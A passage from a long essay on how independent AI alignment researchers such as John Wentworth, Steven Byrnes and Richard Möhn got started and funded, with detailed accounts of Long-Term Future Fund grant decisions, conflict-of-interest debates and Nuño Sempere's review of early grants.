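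The disagreement is about who can tell good alignment research from bad. Wentworth answered that private funders had generally understood the problem well enough to choose. If so, academics could presumably learn to judge the research too, which weakens the case for working outside universities. Private funders are also guessing if nobody can judge it.

### Hamming's question and the rest of Wentworth's advice

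According to Wentworth, the most common mistake among newcomers was not knowing what the main obstacles to alignment were or how their own work would help remove them. His remedy was Hamming's question, which came from Hamming's lunches with the chemists at Bell Labs. Hamming first asked them what the important problems in their field were. About a week later, he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wasn't going to lead to anything important.

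Wentworth meant the question as a test for applicants to give themselves. In the comments he explained why he thought a clear answer was nearly enough to get a grant. He had been comparing notes with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed applications for the fund. They expected to rank applicants quite differently but to mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. There was enough money to support a project with a plausible account of how it could help, even if they thought that account was probably wrong. This is hits-based giving, which means funding many uncertain projects in the expectation that a few successes will justify the rest.

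Good answers to Hamming's question were therefore so valuable partly because funders had enough money to support them all. When money is short, funders have to rank the answers, and Wentworth and Hubinger expected to disagree about the ranking.

Wentworth next advised researchers to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He quoted Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who had noticed that people who set off in a direction "no one else has tried" mostly end up in the most obvious one. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and the gas example shows what he gained from the last two. He warned that someone who knew only programming and a little machine learning would probably find that others had already had their idea.

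One reader asked whether this meant studying geology instead of economics, since fewer alignment researchers know any geology. Wentworth replied that people who studied whatever seemed useful for the problem would end up different enough from one another, but that someone studying only machine learning should branch out.

He also urged newcomers to write down the reasoning that had actually led them to their strategy, because arguments they came up with afterwards would not make it any more correct. He recommended putting examples at the start of a post, because even technical readers often skip dense mathematics. Another reader, who had a bachelor's degree in AI and enough savings for about three years, planned to spend eight weeks on a problem and then apply for a grant with the results. Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks and said that writing up the process mattered more than the results.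 This is sensible advice for beginners, who are unlikely to solve much in three months but can show how they think.

Careful writing does not guarantee readers. Wentworth acknowledged that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, and he advised newcomers to message people directly and ask for comments. A 50-year-old independent researcher wrote more bluntly that the forum could be seen either as a place that welcomes every new idea or as one where researchers with particular tastes in problems and methods gather. He warned that good ideas might get little response there and that newcomers should not tie their self-worth to it.

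### Whether the route requires a PhD

Wentworth says that alignment research needs no PhD but probably needs graduate-level skills, and both are true of him. His work on natural latents, for instance, takes a good command of probability and information theory. He has no PhD, but his undergraduate courses had given him most of the training.

Wentworth also did not write the guide mainly for people without credentials. He thought the field had recruited too many undergraduates, and he hoped to attract older people with broad technical knowledge. He mentioned postgraduates and adjunct professors, who he thought could probably earn more from alignment grants than from their current jobs. He knew a few people who believed that less than a full undergraduate education could be enough, but he gave no examples of anyone who had succeeded with less.

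A PhD may not be the best way to acquire the skills either. A seventh-year PhD student pointed out that Wentworth was asking for knowledge both advanced and broad, whereas doctoral programmes become narrow after the first year or so. The student's own thesis was very unlikely to be useful in alignment. The student advised treating only the first couple of years as preparation, and not assuming that finishing was worthwhile. A self-taught person could in principle cover the same material, but would need another way to check that they had understood it.

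### Funding and criticism since 2021

In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund paid Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. Hubinger, a guest manager in that round, was excited about the project but said he would have supported it even if he had not been. He thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue ideas that excited nobody else. His evidence that Wentworth had done good work was mainly the forum posts, of which *Alignment By Default* was his favourite. He also cited the good opinion of Garrabrant and Demski at MIRI. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) report lists another $50,000 for Wentworth, which the fund recommended to a private donor instead of paying itself.

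Other researchers were less impressed by the results. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theorems, then criticised the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. They noted that nobody had run a major empirical test almost two years after he announced the project, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. Wentworth answered that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was legible to others, and that he was still working out the details. This is a weak defence, because he had told newcomers to make their reasoning legible. Another reviewer, who had spent part of the previous year studying the work, admired Wentworth's ambition and intuitions but found that the technical ideas looked worse on close inspection.

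Wentworth and Lorell answered part of this criticism in 2025 with full proofs that allow for approximation. Their evidence that minds converge on the same concepts came mostly from existing observations. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could refer to. Engineers can also join parts of separately trained neural networks into a working network.

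The observations about neural networks have another explanation. Today's networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may be converging on a human view of the world rather than one that any mind would reach. A stronger test would use systems that had learned from data people didn't make.

The agenda is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, puts it at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. It now has funding from a different source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by his co-author, David Lorell. The donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, receives both grants.

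Twelve evaluators in three groups advised Tallinn on that round. The main group, which included Soares, recommended $108,000 for Wentworth. A group concerned with freedom recommended $120,000, and a group concerned with fairness recommended nothing. The remaining $30,000 came from a formula that averaged the views of all twelve.

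## Steven Byrnes, who began alignment research as a hobby

Unlike Wentworth, Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, kept his job until he had a grant. For two years he did alignment research in his spare time while working and raising children.

Byrnes had more formal training than Muehlhauser, Soares, Turner or Wentworth had when they started. On his website, he lists a Harvard degree in physics and mathematics, a physics PhD from Berkeley with a dissertation on solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry, and three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. From 2015 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory, on projects including atomic clocks, telescopes and navigation algorithms. He lacked training in machine learning or neuroscience, both of which his alignment research would need.

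In an interview with Liron Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), Byrnes recalled that in 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He left the problem to other people because, he said, he was a physicist and "what do I know about AI?" Over the next few years he learned a little about AI through his job.

### Comments, a talk and some bad ideas

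Alignment was Byrnes's fourth long-running internet hobby. He had written many of Wikipedia's physics articles, then spent four years on a blog about cold fusion, a supposed nuclear reaction at around room temperature. Physicists had long dismissed it, but he wanted to check for himself, and after 29 posts he concluded that they were right. By the time he took up alignment, around March 2019, he had practice working through an unfamiliar literature and arguing about it in public.

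Byrnes thought he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts, and perhaps explain the field to beginners. He started by writing an introductory talk, because he finds it easier to study a subject when he needs it for something. He gave the talk to one audience, then tried and failed to give it to a second.

In his early comments on LessWrong, Byrnes often asked for explanations. He also made claims and let others criticize them. In one thread he argued that nothing pushes an AI's top-level goals in any particular direction, with two exceptions: random drift and programmers rewriting the code. After some replies, he listed six exceptions, credited two other users for their contributions, and asked whether he had missed any.

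He then had some original ideas, which he later judged to be bad. He has not said which ones he meant, but two early posts fit the description. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he proposed an AI that answers questions using a model of the world that contains no concept of the AI itself. Such a system would not work out how its answers might change the world, because it would not know that it could change anything. Byrnes labelled the post "preliminary brainstorming" and asked readers to point out problems and earlier literature. One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe, but objected that nobody knew how to build one and that Byrnes's own examples would not produce one.

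Byrnes replaced that post with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and self-supervised learning means training a system to predict some parts of its data from other parts. He suggested that systems built this way could, within certain limits, be safe and unambitious. A reader asked how far people should trust such a system's advice on building safe AI if it answers moral questions by repeating the average opinion in its training data. Byrnes thanked the reader for a "really helpful comment". He later added a note at the top of the post saying that the direction no longer excited him.

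A doctoral supervisor might have rejected both ideas before anyone else saw them. Byrnes had no supervisor in alignment, and unpaid strangers rejected them instead.

In 2019 Byrnes heard a podcast that led him to the subject he stayed with. On it, Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the brain, argued that the neocortex, about 70% of the human brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Hawkins expected to work out the algorithm and use it to build AGI. Byrnes was not convinced by all the details, but as far as he could see, nobody in AI safety was asking what would follow if Hawkins was right. He began teaching himself neuroscience to find out.

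### A rejection and a second funder

Byrnes started looking for money to do alignment research full time around June 2020. He had been blogging about his newer ideas for about a year when he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned him down. The fund's managers told him exactly what he would need if he applied again. He found the advice hard to follow in the time he had, but gradually began working through it. Meanwhile, people passed his rejected application around, and a few months later he had an offer from another source.

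When he announced the grant on LessWrong, Byrnes thanked the alignment researcher Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their money, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where to donate all of it. The grant covered one year, and he began full-time work in March 2021. He planned to immerse himself in current thinking about how the brain works and apply it to AI safety. Another of Barnes's grantees welcomed him to the "small family" and remarked on how different their projects were.

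Byrnes did not say what had persuaded Barnes, so we can only guess how much his posts influenced her decision. A reference from his old laboratory would have covered his work on solar cells, but the posts let anyone who received his application check more than a year of his writing on alignment, including his bad ideas and how he responded when people pointed out the flaws.

The posts had also won him supporters. One reader replied to his announcement that they sometimes plotted how to help people go full time, Byrnes in particular, and were pleased it had happened without them. Somebody must also have thought the application was worth forwarding. The writing seems to have helped Byrnes, like Turner and Wentworth, partly by attracting people who would speak up for him.

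The fund Wentworth recommended rejected Byrnes, even though he had been writing for longer than many applicants. His rejection suggests that Wentworth was too optimistic in advising that a clear account of the problem and a plan is nearly enough to get paid. Byrnes got funding elsewhere, so he could start without completing the list of improvements from the fund that rejected him.

Grants supported him until August 2022. Since then his funding has come from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, where Byrnes is a research fellow. In a comment on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, he wrote that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He was explaining why he donates to Lightcone, so he was hardly neutral, but it is hard to see how else Barnes would have noticed a solar-cell physicist.

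### A brain that learns and a brain that steers

Byrnes's main idea, set out in the post *Two subsystems* from his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, is that one part of the brain learns and another directs that learning. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex. Its outputs are more or less random early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified instincts and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In his account, a squirrel and a human learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

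Byrnes does not claim to have invented the division, and credits Hawkins and others with similar versions. The harder question is how fixed instincts can respond to things a person has learned. Genes cannot contain a rule about the word "spider", because they cannot determine in advance which neurons will come to represent it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone* (2025), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone worked through Byrnes's answer:

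1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person. A primitive visual system in the steering part detects it, without any concept of a spider, and the person flinches. The flinch comes with a negative reward.
2. A group of neurons in the learning part tries to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. These neurons can draw on everything the person has learned about the world, and they strengthen their links to whatever improves the prediction.
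3. The neurons for "spider" improve it, so the link to them survives.
4. Later, somebody says that there is a spider on the person's back. The person sees nothing, but the word activates the prediction, and the prediction sets off the old instinct.

Byrnes calls these predictors "Thought Assessors" and thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. They would also explain how someone can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a famous scientist, although people have no innate concept of a scientist.

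Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that learns as the cortex does. Its programmers will have to choose what to reward, and its alignment will depend on that choice. They could leave out everything that makes people kind. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. A brain-like AI might therefore be as capable as a person but care only about a company's bank balance.

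In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year, Byrnes described two possible solutions. One is to give the AI a desire directly, such as a wish to obey the law, once it has learned enough to have the concept. But the AI keeps learning, and the desire may not survive as its concepts change. The other is to work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar into the reward. But those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power. Byrnes, who compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, thinks both plans have severe and possibly unsolvable problems, but he has no better ones.

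### What specialists make of it

Marblestone has been the most enthusiastic specialist. He used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, a science nonprofit. His Asterisk essay, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature" and presents some evidence for it. For example, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had specified those regions in detail and left the cortex fairly generic. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company.

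This evidence supports the general division better than it supports the Thought Assessors. Marblestone himself considers the theory "far from validated in its details", and he told Patel it was "very speculative". He thinks testing it would probably take several years and very large brain-mapping projects. He also has ties to Byrnes, who thanks him among his collaborators and test readers, so he is not a detached judge.

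Beyond Marblestone's essay, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, gives Byrnes's proposal its own section and cites his blog posts directly. Byrnes had not needed formal publication to get hired, but several researchers told him that they wanted to cite his series and could not, or would not, put Alignment Forum posts in a bibliography. So in 2025 he turned the 15 posts into a 200-page document on a preprint server, a site where scientists share papers before peer review.

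Byrnes has considered peer-reviewed journals but keeps deciding against them, relying instead on readers to catch his mistakes. In 2025 his coworker Seth Herd found one in a draft about social drives that was serious enough to make Byrnes rethink and rewrite the whole thing. It is unclear whether his readers include enough neuroscientists. Byrnes joked to Shapira that he would fail a neuroscience quiz by giving answers that were "wrong according to the textbooks, but correct according to me", and a specialist reviewer should look at that kind of disagreement.

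On the other hand, a university might never have let him do the work. Academics have little reason to attempt such a synthesis because, as Marblestone pointed out to Patel, it is hard to get a paper out of one, train a graduate student on it or name the next experiment.

By September 2026 Byrnes had 31,464 karma on the forum that Lightcone Infrastructure runs, but his scores don't reliably show what specialists think of the theory. His long July post on alignment through human-like social drives, which is close to the centre of his research, scored 74, while a six-minute read in August about how language models can go wrong scored 382.

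The research's value for AI safety also depends on Byrnes's forecast that large language models will stop improving before they become AGI and that brain-like systems will overtake them. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models get there first, the theory may have little to offer AI safety even if it is right about brains. In January 2026 Byrnes revised his series and, according to a summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, argued that language models still had large gaps in planning and acting on their own over long periods. They have since improved at this and have not plateaued. His more cautious argument holds up better. He argues that nobody knows which kind of AI will turn out to be the dangerous one, and that far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AI.

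### Starting beside a full-time job

Byrnes took almost no financial risk, and he lost time but no income when the fund rejected him. He was also free to spend his first months on a talk that hardly anybody heard and on ideas that did not work. Someone living on savings would have felt pressure to produce a convincing plan much sooner.

Byrnes took two years to go from first interest to full-time work, with little rest. He described long internet hobbies as "frankly pretty exhausting", especially with a full-time job and children, and expected this one to be his last. His job protected him from the effects of the rejection but left him too little time to act on the fund's advice. He acknowledged that some jobs use up all of a person's time or energy, and people in those jobs can't really take his route.

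*Some advice on independent research*, a LessWrong post by a PhD student who did such research on the side, describes an apparent paradox: anyone good enough to do it well could usually get a job at an institution, and anyone else will probably do it badly. Byrnes became independent because he did not want to move to another city, and few of the organisations that might have hired him accepted remote workers. He was not trying to work alone. Astera did not require him to move, and its page *Steve Byrnes* still describes him as a Boston-area physicist.

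The work also suits him. Byrnes told Shapira that he hates hands-on work and management and is bad at both, but likes "patiently arguing on technical points online for extended periods of time". He has noticed other independent researchers struggling with parts of the job that come easily to him. Richard Möhn, for example, left after four years.

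## The 2019 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund to independent researchers

In April 2019, a year before it turned Byrnes down, the Long-Term Future Fund backed people with much less public writing on alignment than he had. It gave three of them $30,000 each, and the manager who recommended them relied largely on his conversations with them. Turner and Wentworth, who also received grants, had posts that anyone could read.

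### How the managers chose

The fund had five managers, all unpaid volunteers with other work. They took applications for about a month, then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two more weeks. The fund received nearly 100 applications and recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

Habryka described the process in the comments on that announcement. Each manager scored the applications from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video meetings about every application that at least one of them liked, and followed up with some applicants and referees. Almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

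Some managers disliked adding up scores because it favours proposals that everyone mildly likes. Five scores of +1 total 5, while one +5, one −1 and three zeros total 4. Halfway through the review they tried a second method, in which each manager could allocate 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a choice, and could suggest uses for another 45%. The managers added up those suggestions until the money ran out. The two methods gave almost the same list, and the managers went with the second. If the budget was close to the total they recommended, 15% came to about $138,000, enough for one manager to fund all three of the $30,000 grants without persuading anyone else.

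The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the fund's money, then reviewed the grants itself. It paid 21 of them, worth $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's official record. Private donors paid for the other two. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout, which the charity considered outside the fund's historical scope. The other was $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky. A donor funded that grant before the charity had decided on it.

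Applicants whom nobody on the fund knew had a harder time getting grants. Habryka said he had turned down some good plans because he couldn't assess the person behind them without a lot more work. He estimated that interviews and reference checks would take five to ten hours per applicant, and without them he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Reviewing the whole round anonymously would have taken another 250 to 500 hours. One reader was unhappy that getting a grant might depend heavily on knowing a fund manager. Another suggested judging proposals blind, and a third wanted the fund to spend about 5% of its money on staff.

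Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written about. He gave weight to references from people whose judgment he trusted, and to good judgment that applicants had shown in public, for instance on LessWrong. The fund had also deliberately recruited managers with different networks, and Habryka was the only one who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area full time. So a stranger could, at least in principle, get a grant through public writing, but one with neither posts nor contacts depended on a manager finding those five to ten hours.

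### Three grants based on conversations

Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the three $30,000 grants, described all of them as "deconfusion research", meaning work to make vague concepts clear enough to reason about. He mentions no forum posts by any of the three recipients in his write-ups.

Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study two problems in AI safety through biology. One is safe exploration, or how a system can try new things without causing a disaster. The other is robustness to distributional shift, or how a system can keep working when conditions differ from those it learned in. In his application, Kunapuli pointed out that a helpful mutation in one organism changes the conditions for every species around it, and the ecosystem may settle into a new stable state or collapse. Yet most mutations neither kill their hosts nor bring down an ecosystem, which is surprising given how complicated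 ecosystems are. Kunapuli hoped to learn how these harms are usually avoided in nature.

The analogy between ecosystems and safe exploration by AI is flawed, because ecosystems survive most mutations partly because individual organisms can die with little effect on the whole, and nobody would want a powerful AI to explore on the assumption that individual deaths are acceptable. Still, Kunapuli was asking a recognisable research question. He had spent a summer doing research at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months as co-founder and chief operating officer of an AI hardware startup. Zhu listed no degree or publications for him.

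Anand Srinivasan had left MIT without a degree. At MIT he worked on image classification and on a method for finding structure in data. Other people later developed the same method independently and published it at a leading machine-learning conference. After MIT, he spent two years as chief technology officer of a software company, managing six engineers.

Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent, based on its architecture and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, which can represent patterns on a Go board and sequences of future moves but has no way to represent a plan to seize power. Researchers can see this intuitively for AlphaGo, but their intuitions are less reliable for more general systems, and companies racing to release a product have a reason to convince themselves it is safe. A proof would be harder to dismiss. The goal is sensible, but AlphaGo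 is about the easiest case, because Go has fixed rules and a small board, whereas a language model can readily represent a plan to seize power.

David Girardo's project was the most abstract. He was looking for the basic building blocks of hierarchical abstractions, using type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience. Zhu gave no details of Girardo's education or employment, but Girardo had a reference from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI.

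Zhu gave nearly identical reasons each time. He found the research directions promising, or "very promising" in Girardo's case, and wrote of each man that "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him". He mentioned no doubts about any of them. In the same report, Habryka recommended Turner's research but explained at length why he was sceptical of it.

Conversation can be good evidence, because Zhu could ask a follow-up question whenever an answer was vague and see at once whether the person had thought about it. Someone writing an essay has weeks to hide such gaps in their thinking. But a conversation leaves no record, so donors had to trust Zhu, while anyone who doubted Habryka's opinion of Turner could read Turner's posts.

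The grants with thin explanations seem to have attracted less criticism than those with Habryka's long write-ups, which gave critics something to argue with. One reader went through more than 180 comments on the announcement and listed the four grants that had drawn repeated objections: the Harry Potter books, $70,000 to the forecasting site Metaculus, and two $20,000 grants to people without a specific project. None of Zhu's three grants was on the list.

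Zhu arranged for researchers at MIRI to assess the quality of the work, which was reasonable for conceptual research that few people could judge. But they would assess it after the fund had spent the money, and MIRI was not entirely separate from the decision, since one of its researchers had recommended Girardo. By then MIRI kept most of its own research private by default, so donors had little reason to expect a public assessment.

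It is unclear what the three grants produced. A simple search for Kunapuli and Srinivasan by name turns up no published results from their projects. The projects may still have been useful, because research of this kind can end up in private notes or influence other people's thinking. But without known results, an outsider can't use these grants to judge whether Zhu's conversations were a good guide.

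### Friends, housemates and a former co-founder

Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a company he founded with Zhu, which Zhu mentioned in his write-up as part of Srinivasan's background. Their two years of working together had presumably taught Zhu things about Srinivasan's reliability that he could not have learned from forum posts. They had also given Zhu a personal reason to want Srinivasan to do well.

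This came up more often in the next round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report lists 13 grants worth $415,697. Zhu wrote up four of them and disclosed a potential conflict of interest in three:

- Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills. He was living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs for him, an arrangement that lasted about six weeks.
- Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, received $10,000. Its chief executive was a friend of Zhu's and had once been his housemate.
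- Alexander Siegenfeld, a fifth-year physics PhD student at MIT, received $20,000 to study complex systems. He and Zhu had been friends since they were undergraduates there.

The fourth grant went to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who received $30,000 for about 18 months of research on self-reference. MIRI had already offered him an internship.

The fund supported Lynn although he had not finished his undergraduate degree, and Zhu thought he would do more good by developing his skills than by completing it. To compensate for the conflict of interest, Habryka added his own assessment, citing Lynn's help with two summer programmes for talented students and his results in mathematics olympiads. Habryka considered olympiad results among the best available predictors of progress on the core problems of AI safety.

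According to Habryka, a manager with a possible conflict of interest described it in the scoring spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. If the person's vote affected the outcome, the published report mentioned the conflict.

In early 2020 he put a more formal version up for comment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback* would have required a manager to withdraw over a close family tie, or over a romantic relationship that was current or had ended within the past year. Managers would only have had to disclose housemates, close friends, and collaborators on a significant project, meaning one with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. Ordinary friendship would have required neither disclosure nor withdrawal. Zhu's history with Srinivasan would have required disclosure, unless the two still had financial ties,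 which a separate policy covered.

Several readers thought this too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw whenever a close friend or current collaborator applied. Another thought withdrawing would do little harm, because the manager could still share what they knew with the other managers, who would have to investigate the applicant themselves.

Habryka answered that the other managers wouldn't have time. Usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The fund could spend at most about an hour in total on each grant. If the informed manager withdrew, he expected the others either to drop the application or to take their colleague's word for it, which would make the decision less transparent. He preferred to seek more outside references when the only strong supporters had a conflict of interest. He also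 objected that strict rules would penalize managers for getting to know promising people.

He was probably right about what would happen, given how little time the managers had. But his argument also shows that the ordinary safeguard was weak, because when only one manager understands a project, the others already rely on that manager's judgment, whether or not there is a conflict of interest. An independent opinion matters more than who votes. The August report included one for Lynn, but the April report gave donors none for Srinivasan, although at least one other manager had probably supported the grant.

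### Why the fund had chosen so few forum writers

After the August round, a reader asked why so few of the funded independent researchers had an online presence. The reader knew of only two who did, Turner and David Manheim. The reader would have looked first for people to fund among those who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five: Wentworth, Byrnes, Hubinger, Morgan Sinclaire and a user called Ofer G.

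The reader suggested several explanations. Perhaps forum writers weren't applying. Perhaps people who worked in private were better, or had stronger credentials, such as success in mathematics contests. Or perhaps the managers were easier to impress in person and didn't follow online discussions closely.

Habryka's main answer was that few forum writers had applied. Zhu had instead found some of the grantees by networking, which Habryka conceded "tends to select on some slightly different things". He also acknowledged that he and the reader might disagree about which online contributions showed competence.

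Jan Kulveit, the commenter who rated people met at private retreats above LessWrong writers on average, agreed that the best LessWrong writers weren't applying. He doubted that the managers were overlooking these writers, because he expected Habryka to be biased in their favour.

Kulveit may have been right about the average, but the comparison is uneven because somebody has already chosen the people at a private retreat, whereas anyone can post on LessWrong. A funder deciding whom to back needs to know how the best forum writers compare with the people at the retreat. The reader said they had no easy way into private discussions, as they had not been invited to some workshops and could not justify the cost of travelling to others.

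Sinclaire objected to private research on different grounds. He wrote that he was sceptical of funded researchers who posted nothing, unless they had done good alignment research before. He acknowledged that writing up ideas is hard work he would have loved to skip too, but argued that a field makes no progress if nobody can build on anyone else's thinking.

The reader had no inside information but picked out, from their posts alone, at least three people whom funders or employers would soon pay. By the spring of 2021 Wentworth and Byrnes both had grants, and Hubinger was working at MIRI. One reader's five favourites are hardly a fair sample, though, and it is easier to follow the careers of people who write in public.

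### Sempere's review of the early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. The recipients had been given at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, deliberately keeping the searches brief, and compared what he found with the purpose of the grant, or with something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

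| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. (The 23 grants in the table come from two rounds, so they are not the same as the 23 recommended in April.)

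Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%. Grants that did at least as well as expected received 41% of the money and made up 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%. He found very little about six others, which had received more than a third of the money. The share by number would stay at 48% if all six failed and rise to 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere followed up on a number of the grants, and some of those seemed to have led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

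It is hard to say whether these figures are good. Sempere was disappointed at first, then considered that a fund making risky bets should have many failures. One commenter wondered whether so many successes meant the fund was avoiding risk, and also pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the value. Under hits-based giving, the size of the best results matters more than how many grants met expectations, and the review did not measure size.

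Sempere published only two of his verdicts on individual grants because he thought a negative public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, so readers cannot tell whether or how he rated Kunapuli, Srinivasan or Girardo. Neither published verdict concerned a research grant. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other grantee ran a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere relied on the organiser's own account.

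Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, which supports starting out by working in public. He suggested a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He noted that this has drawbacks, the most obvious being that some people can't afford to work unpaid.

He told a commenter that individual researchers had mostly done well, and that the ones who had not done well seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he had not seen their applications, and he admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. He also said that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare them with.

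Later evaluations are scarce. In a 2024 discussion of the fund's past grants, one forum writer said that an investigation two years earlier had found no published assessments of past grants by EA Funds, the group that included this fund. EA Funds had by then received about $50 million. When someone mentioned Sempere's review, the writer had not known about it but replied that two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall picture. The fund therefore relied on forum records, references and conversations for years without publishing any systematic check of which worked best.

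### The dispute over long-term independent research

Sempere's finding about individuals was soon used as evidence in an argument over the high bar Gleave set for long-term independent research. Gleave had mentioned the bar in May 2021 when explaining why he made an exception for Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year.

Gleave gave three reasons for funding Shimi in the Long-Term Future Fund's report. Shimi had a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, so he had some research experience and was more likely to make progress with little supervision. Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. And Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but was struggling to find one during the pandemic. Gleave also admired a literature review Shimi had posted on the Alignment Forum about what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations.

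Shimi's doctorate was in another subject, but it still counted as evidence that he could work alone. Nobody had publicly asked Kunapuli, Srinivasan or Girardo for similar evidence two years earlier. They planned for MIRI to assess their work, but a weekly mentor can notice a project going wrong while there is still time to change it.

A critic on the EA Forum inferred from Gleave's remark and similar ones that the managers were sceptical of independent researchers, and contrasted this with Sempere's evidence that individuals had done better than organisations. Habryka rejected that summary of his views. He said he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. He expected many great things to come out of independent research, but thought it was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who would waste their talents and might become miserable. Another participant,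 speaking for the fund, said it wanted to avoid paying people to work alone if they might do much better in an organisation.

The critic thought Habryka was drawing too fine a distinction, and argued that if the worry was wasted talent, graduate school was a bigger risk because it lasts five to ten times as long, yet the fund paid for some people's doctorates. Habryka replied that he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but that the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length because people who are a bad fit often quit. The critic also argued that applicants know their own psychology and prospects far better than a busy grantmaker does.

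Sempere's review can't settle this because it covered only people who had already passed the fund's scrutiny, and their success may show that the scrutiny worked. To show that the bar was too high, the critic would need to know how the rejected applicants would have done with a grant. Byrnes is one rejected applicant who did well, but he had another funder. The comparison with organisations also doesn't address Gleave's worry, which was whether the same person would do better with colleagues.

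As a remedy, the critic proposed telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return any unspent money. Habryka thought the fund had already done this a few times, but he would have had to check the records to be sure.

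## Richard Möhn, who left after four years

Richard Möhn had already given up independent research by the time of that argument. He was a programmer in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and stopped in March 2020, after two funds had turned him down. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, which he posted on LessWrong as rmoehn (2020), describes what he had done and where he thought he had gone wrong. He blamed only himself and told readers to stay in the field.

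Möhn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades. He had no research degree, and thought he knew less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research than most young alignment researchers. He rated himself above most of them at making software, writing and working professionally, but these skills seemed to matter less.

### What Möhn worked on

| Period | Work | Support |
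|---|---|---|
| April 2016 – March 2017 | Experiments on interrupting AI systems while they learn from rewards | Research student at Kagoshima University |
| April – December 2017 | A planning program, meant to persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to hire him | Part-time job |
| December 2017 – April 2018 | Helping other people earn money for charitable causes | Part-time job |
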